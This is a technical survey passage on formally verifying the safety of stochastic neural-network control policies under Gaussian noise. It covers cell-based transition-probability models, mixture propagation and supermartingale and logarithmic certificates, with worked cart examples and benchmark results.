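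They compared the bounds on a system with three state variables over 60 steps. At step 9, the sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential margins were equal near δ = 0.0045, and the sub-Gaussian margin was tighter below that value. At δ = 0.001, the sub-exponential margin leveled off over the run, while the sub-Gaussian margin depended on the choice of variance proxy. Minimizing the trace of the proxy matrix at each step made the margin grow substantially. A simpler proxy with the same value in every direction grew much more slowly and is guaranteed to converge. Using only the covariance would require a margin of 31.6 standard deviations at δ = 0.001.

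These bounds each hold at a single step, so limiting the total failure probability of a 20-step run to 0.001 means using δ = 0.00005 at each step. That value is well within the range where the sub-Gaussian bound was tighter in their example.

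## Keeping the whole Gaussian: transition probabilities and supermartingale certificates

Cutting off tails and building probabilistic tubes both count every run that leaves some set as a failure. An analysis can avoid this by averaging over the whole Gaussian, weighting each noise value by its probability. One method divides the state space into cells and computes the probability of moving from each cell to every other. Another finds a function of the state that is high on unsafe states but rises so slowly on average that the system is unlikely to reach those values.

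The published work covers deterministic policies π in plants with a random disturbance ω, so that x' = f(x, π(x), ω). None of the papers below tests a policy that samples its actions. Their results also apply to sampled actions under the substitution already used for tanh policies, in which π(x) returns μ(x) and σ(x), ω is ε, and f computes the action, applies any clip or tanh, and updates the plant's state. If σ is constant and the action enters the plant linearly, the noise again adds δ·B·σ·ε to the state, where δ is the time step.

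### Transition probabilities between cells

From position x, the cart lands between a and b with probability

Φ((b − 0.9x)/(0.1σ)) − Φ((a − 0.9x)/(0.1σ))

if we again ignore the motor's limits. A cell contains many positions, so the verifier takes the lowest and highest value over the cell. With σ = 0.5, a cart between 0 and 0.1 stays in that cell with a probability between 0.48 and 0.68. These ranges make the model an IMDP, and robust value iteration bounds the failure probability as it does for a softmax policy.

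A Gaussian action can carry the system beyond any finite grid, so the model needs an extra failed state that receives all the probability leaving the grid. For the cart, this doesn't overstate the failure probability, because the grid covers exactly the safe region. If a variable such as speed has no safety limit, the grid still has to end somewhere, and harmless runs that leave it count as failures. The effect is similar to that of tail mass, except that each state contributes only its own probability of leaving the grid, which is tiny near the middle.

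For σ = 0.5 and 20 steps, the failure bound is 0.028 with cells 0.2 wide, a few in a million with cells 0.1 wide, and around 10⁻¹¹ with cells 0.05 wide. The bound falls this fast because the model allows the cart to move to the outer edge of its cell at every step, which pushes it outward by half a cell width on average. With cells 0.2 wide, that push is about 0.1 per step, as large as the policy's correction at the edge of the safe region.

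Action noise can cause a problem that state noise does not. A motor usually changes a robot's velocity directly and its position only through the velocity. The current state then fully determines the next position, and the Gaussian spreads probability only along the velocity axis. Along the position axis, the model has to allow for every cell that the successor region overlaps, as it did for the three-command cart on the wider grid.

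### ReLU controllers and robot navigation

In *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built such a model for linear plants with Gaussian noise. Their cells are polytopes, regions with flat sides. To bound the probability of moving from one cell to another, they pick a value q and use a solver to check whether any state in the first cell could reach the second with probability at least q. If none can, q is an upper bound, and they lower the bound by binary search. The solver encodes the ReLU network exactly, as Bacci and Parker's tool does.

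The query bounds the probability of landing in the target cell without integrating the Gaussian over it. The cell is a polytope, the overlap of one half-space per side, so the probability of landing in it can't exceed the probability of landing in any one of those half-spaces. Sun and colleagues use the smallest of these half-space probabilities as the bound. This choice makes the constraints convex, but the bound is loose for small cells. If a cell is 0.01 wide and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the probability of landing in it is at most 0.08, while the half-space bound is 0.54. Making such cells smaller barely lowers the bound, even though the exact probability shrinks with the cell.

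The upper bounds for all target cells can then add up to far more than 1. Sun and colleagues correct for this by assigning probability to the most dangerous cells first, as in robust value iteration. They also merge target cells that lie far apart. No single state is likely to reach both, so the probability of reaching either is only slightly above the larger of the two bounds.

The test case was a point-shaped robot that uses laser distance readings to steer around a walled workspace, with a network of 32 neurons in three hidden layers. Over horizons of 3, 6 and 9 steps, the bounds were tighter than those of an older interval-model method on the same coarse partition. For one cell, all the bounds were above the failure rate in about 10,000 simulated runs, but the gap widened as the horizon grew. The model has no failed state for runs that the noise carries out of the workspace, so a user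 would need to add one. The recursion bounds only the probability of being in an unsafe state at the final step, so covering collisions at any step requires making the unsafe states permanent.

### Approximating the state's distribution by a mixture

A grid model covers every state the system could start from. If the starting state or its distribution is known, the analyst can instead track the state's distribution from step to step. After one step from a fixed state, this distribution is Gaussian, but if the plant or policy is nonlinear, it generally has no simple formula at later steps.

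*Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification* (Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues, 2024) replaces the state's distribution with a mixture, a weighted sum of Gaussians. At each step, the method divides the state space into regions and chooses a representative point in each. The next mixture has one Gaussian per region, centered where the representative point would move without noise and weighted by the region's current probability.

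They measure the error by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The true probability of being in an unsafe state is then at most the mixture's probability plus the error. Each step adds at most

Σ_k w_k · max over x in region k of TV(x, x_k)

to the error, where w_k is the region's weight, x_k is its representative point, and TV(x, x_k) is the distance between the next-state distributions from those two points. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same standard deviation s and means d apart, this distance is 2Φ(d/(2s)) − 1.

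The formula makes small noise difficult, because narrow Gaussians barely overlap even when their centers are close. Figueiredo and colleagues found this for a two-dimensional polynomial system after a single step:

| Noise variance | Error on the first grid | Gaussians | Error after five refinements | Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 121 | 0.002 | 31,070 |
| 0.1 | 0.061 | 124 | 0.003 | 59,660 |
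| 0.01 | 0.205 | 115 | 0.007 | 112,994 |
| 0.001 | 0.471 | 127 | 0.020 | 127,220 |

They also applied the method to a linear system that drifts past an unsafe region over ten steps. At step 6, the simulated probability of being inside the region was 38.0% and the bound was 42.1%. By step 10, the system had passed the region and the simulated probability was 0.0%, but the bound was still 6.2% because errors had accumulated. The bound is accurate enough to compare two risky plans but too coarse to certify that failure is rare.

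On the cart, the error at step 20 would stay below 0.001 only if each step added at most 0.00005. With σ = 0.5, this requires regions about 0.000014 wide, or roughly 70,000 of them between −0.5 and 0.5. The work grows with the square of that number, so each step would need about 5 billion integrals. The bound also covers only one step at a time, and adding up the errors for all 20 steps would require regions about ten times narrower. For a motor that acts only on velocity, the total variation bound fails because two states with different next positions have next-state distributions that don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1 however close the positions are.

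The Wasserstein distance does not have this problem, because it measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti, 2025) constructs similar mixtures with a guaranteed bound on the error in this distance. The method also works when the initial and noise distributions are known only approximately. If the plant brings any two states closer together at each step, the error settles at a finite value however long the run is.

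Figueiredo and colleagues point out that closeness in Wasserstein distance doesn't guarantee similar probabilities for an event, since a tiny shift can move a distribution across the boundary of the unsafe region. To bound the failure probability, the analyst has to enlarge that region by a margin r. If the 2-Wasserstein (root-mean-square) distance between the true distribution and the mixture is at most θ, the true failure probability at that step is at most the mixture's probability of the enlarged region plus (θ/r)².

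For a neural network model of a pendulum, Adams and colleagues obtained an error of 0.355 after 20 steps with their finest settings. They attribute the growth of the error mainly to loose bounds on how much the network can stretch distances. With an error this large, keeping the extra term at 0.001 would require a margin of about 11, far larger than the pendulum's range of motion. The result is informative for bounding the pendulum's average state, which is how they used it.

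### A supermartingale for the cart

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current one. To apply this to safety, the analyst looks for a function V of the state that is never negative, small at the start and at least 1 in every unsafe state. If V never rises on average, it is unlikely to climb from a small value to 1, so the system is unlikely to reach an unsafe state.

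For a fixed number of steps, V may even rise a little. Suppose that from any safe state its average increase in one step is at most c. Then

P(failure within T steps) ≤ V(x₀) + c·T

To prove this, let W_t = V(x_t) + c·(T − t). On average, the first term rises by at most c at each step and the second falls by exactly c, so W is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at W₀ has probability at most W₀ of ever reaching 1. A failure would bring W to 1 or more, so its probability is at most W₀ = V(x₀) + c·T.

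For the cart, take V = x², which is above 1 in every unsafe state. Since ε has mean 0 and variance 1,

E[V(x')] = E[(0.9x + 0.1σε)²] = 0.81x² + 0.01σ²

The average increase per step is therefore at most 0.01σ², which is 0.0025 for σ = 0.5 and 0.0001 for σ = 0.1. The starting value is at most 0.01, so the failure probability over 20 steps is at most 0.01 + 20·0.0025 = 0.06 for σ = 0.5 and 0.01 + 20·0.0001 = 0.012 for σ = 0.1.

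The calculation uses the whole Gaussian and needs no grid. Both bounds also hold when clipping or tanh keeps the action within the motor's limits. Neither can increase the variance of the action, and with either one the average action still points toward the target and is never larger than the distance to it. The average increase in x² therefore stays at or below 0.01σ².

The same calculation works for a neural policy if σ is constant and the action enters the plant linearly. For a quadratic function V = xᵀPx and independent noise in each action component,

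E[V(x')] = V(x̄') + σ²·δ²·tr(BᵀPB)

where x̄' is the next state without noise and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. The noise adds a constant that doesn't depend on the network. A verifier for deterministic systems then only has to show that V(x̄') ≤ V(x) in every safe state.

### A steeper function

Neither bound for the cart meets the budget of 0.001. The starting value of 0.01 is already too high, so x² would fail even without noise. A function that is much flatter near the target and much steeper near the limit does far better. For V = exp(a·x²), a standard Gaussian integral gives

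E[V(x')] = exp(0.81·a·x²/(1 − 2as²)) / √(1 − 2as²), with s = 0.1σ

If a = 0.095/s², then 1 − 2as² is 0.81 and the right-hand side is exactly V(x)/0.9. So V grows by a factor of at most 1/0.9 per step on average. Ville's inequality, applied to V(x_t) multiplied by (1/0.9)^(T − t), then bounds the failure probability by

(1/0.9)²⁰ · exp(a·(0.01 − 1))

For σ = 0.5, a is 38 and the bound is about 4·10⁻¹⁶. This is close to the true value of below 10⁻¹⁶ and far better than the bound of 0.39 from cutting off each noise value. For σ = 0.1, the bound is around 10⁻⁴⁰⁸. Unlike the result for x², these figures are calculated without the motor's limits, because clipping weakens the policy's correction far from the target, where the exponential is steepest.

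Both certificates need a time limit. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system with added Gaussian noise eventually leaves any bounded safe set. A certificate that never rises on average can therefore prove only that the probability of staying safe forever is at least 0. The probability of reaching a target before becoming unsafe can still be high, and most recent certificates prove bounds on this "reach-avoid" probability.

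For realistic plants, the analyst has to search for V. Cao and colleagues compared polynomials, found by convex optimization, with small neural networks. In a two-species population model with uniform noise, polynomials of degree 12 proved a reach-avoid probability of at least 0.90 in about six seconds, while the neural search did not succeed within its limit of ten rounds. The average of a polynomial can also be computed exactly from the moments of the noise. However, the optimization requires the closed loop to be polynomial, and neural policies generally are not.

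### Averaging a neural certificate

If V is a neural network, its average over the noise has no formula. Random sampling would estimate it but not give a guaranteed bound. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, bound the average by dividing the noise space into cells. In each cell, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound on V at the next state. In the form that *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* uses, the bound is

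E[V(x')] ≤ Σ_i P(ω in cell i) · max over ω in cell i of V(f(x, π(x), ω))

The sum approaches the true average as the cells get smaller. Lechner and colleagues compared the sum with averages over 1,000 samples at 100 states of a pendulum and found that even a modest number of cells gave a tight bound.

This bounds the average at one state, but V must meet its condition everywhere. The verifier checks a grid of states and requires a slightly larger decrease at each one than the condition does. The extra decrease is the grid spacing times a constant that limits how quickly the condition can change between grid points. This constant depends on the Lipschitz constants of V, the policy and the plant. If the check fails at some states, a training program uses them to adjust V, and the verifier repeats the check.

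Lechner and colleagues weight every noise cell by the volume of the largest one, which becomes infinite for unbounded noise such as a Gaussian. Their remedy is the probability integral transform. For a Gaussian, it writes the noise as

ε = Φ⁻¹(p), with p uniform between 0 and 1

The verifier then divides the interval from 0 to 1, and if it makes N equal cells, each has probability 1/N.

### What must hold in the outermost cells

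The transform makes the volumes finite, but the last cell still covers all noise values from Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) to infinity. If V grows to infinity with distance, its maximum over that cell is infinite, and so is the bound. The method works only if V is bounded on the states reachable under noise from the two outermost cells.

For a failure bound, one can cap V at 1, because a run where V reaches 1 already counts as failed. For the cart with σ = 0.5 and V = x² capped at 1, the average computed with N equal cells exceeds the true average by at most 2/N, and nearly all of this excess comes from the two outermost cells. The bound over 20 steps is 0.10 with 1,000 cells and 0.064 with 10,000, compared with 0.06 for the exact average.

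The cells need not be equal, and much smaller outer cells waste less. If the outer cells start at the earlier cut-off of 4.06 standard deviations and V is capped at 1, they add at most 0.001 over the whole run, exactly the same bound that the union bound gives for the tails. The outermost cells therefore act as a tail cut-off, but the rest of the Gaussian keeps its probabilities.

A motor with limits avoids most of this problem. Every noise value in the last cell gives a command of at most 1, so the cart moves by at most 0.1, and V in that cell is only slightly higher than before. With 1,000 equal cells, the bound for the clipped cart is about 0.0604. A tanh policy has the same advantage.

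Lechner and colleagues did not test the transform on unbounded noise. They assume a bounded state space that the system never leaves, and both of their experiments add bounded, triangular noise. Their guarantee also needs a target set that the system can't leave once it has entered, whatever the noise. No bounded set has this property under unclipped Gaussian actions, so their stability proof would apply only to policies whose actions are bounded, for example by clipping or squashing. Cao and colleagues criticize the bounded-space assumption because many systems have no such space. One of their remedies is to require V to be at or above its failure value everywhere outside the space. Another is to stop the run once it becomes unsafe, so that V has to be defined only up to one step beyond the safe region. For the clipped cart, V would then have to be defined only on the interval from −1.1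 to 1.1.

A policy whose σ varies with the state also complicates the grid check, which needs a bound on how much the next state changes between neighboring grid points for any fixed value of the noise ε. A small change in σ(x) moves the action by that change times ε, and ε is unbounded. Clipping or tanh restores a finite bound as long as μ(x) is bounded and σ(x) stays above some positive minimum, but the bound can still be large if the policy has very little noise in some states.

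### Logarithmic certificates

These grid checks take a lot of computation when the probability to be proved, ρ, is close to 1. A standard reach-avoid certificate is at most 1 at the initial states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in the unsafe states. For ρ = 0.999999, the network has to rise from 1 to a million between them, which requires a very large Lipschitz constant and therefore a very fine grid.

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* trains the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. The network then only has to rise from 0 to log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The condition on the average becomes

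log E[exp(V(x'))] ≤ V(x) − η

for some positive η, in every state outside the target where V is still below its failure value. In one worked example with ρ = 0.9999, the logarithmic check allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. The cart's steeper function shows the same effect. At the edge of the safe region exp(38x²) is about 3·10¹⁶, while its logarithm, 38x², is only 38.

The method also tightens the estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant. The usual estimate multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch its input, and is often far too high. The method lowers it by weighting each neuron according to its effect on later layers, and lowers it further by writing the ReLU as the average of x and |x|. For a small example network, the estimate falls from 10 to 6 with the weighting alone, and to 4 with both.

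The experiments compared four versions of the method, each with ten training runs and a limit of 30 minutes. The table shows the average time for the version with both improvements and the highest ρ that the version with neither could prove reliably, meaning that at least eight of the ten runs finished:

| Benchmark | State variables | Highest ρ, neither improvement | Highest ρ, both improvements | Time at that ρ, both improvements |
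|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 0.999999 | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.8 | 0.999999 | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 0.8 | 0.999999 | 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | none | 0.999999 | 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | none | 0.9999 | 400 s |

On a four-dimensional system, the method proved a probability bound of 0.9999 within 90 minutes in five of ten runs. The required computation grows quickly with dimension because the verifier still has to cover the state space with a grid.

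The training program adjusts the policy together with the certificate, so the proof applies to the adjusted policy, and these times do not measure how hard it is to verify an existing policy unchanged. With suitable settings, the method also worked when the starting policy came from other algorithms, including Soft Actor-Critic, though some policies that had been trained longer could not be certified in time.

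The method requires the noise to come from a closed and bounded set, so it can't use Gaussian noise directly. For a clipped or tanh policy with constant σ, the substitution ε = Φ⁻¹(p) replaces the Gaussian noise with a variable p between 0 and 1, whose end points correspond to the two extreme actions. The bounded actions also keep V finite in the outermost cells, so the logarithmic check should work for these policies too, although the paper's experiments don't include them. An unclipped Gaussian policy would need a cap on V or a separate term to account for the tails.
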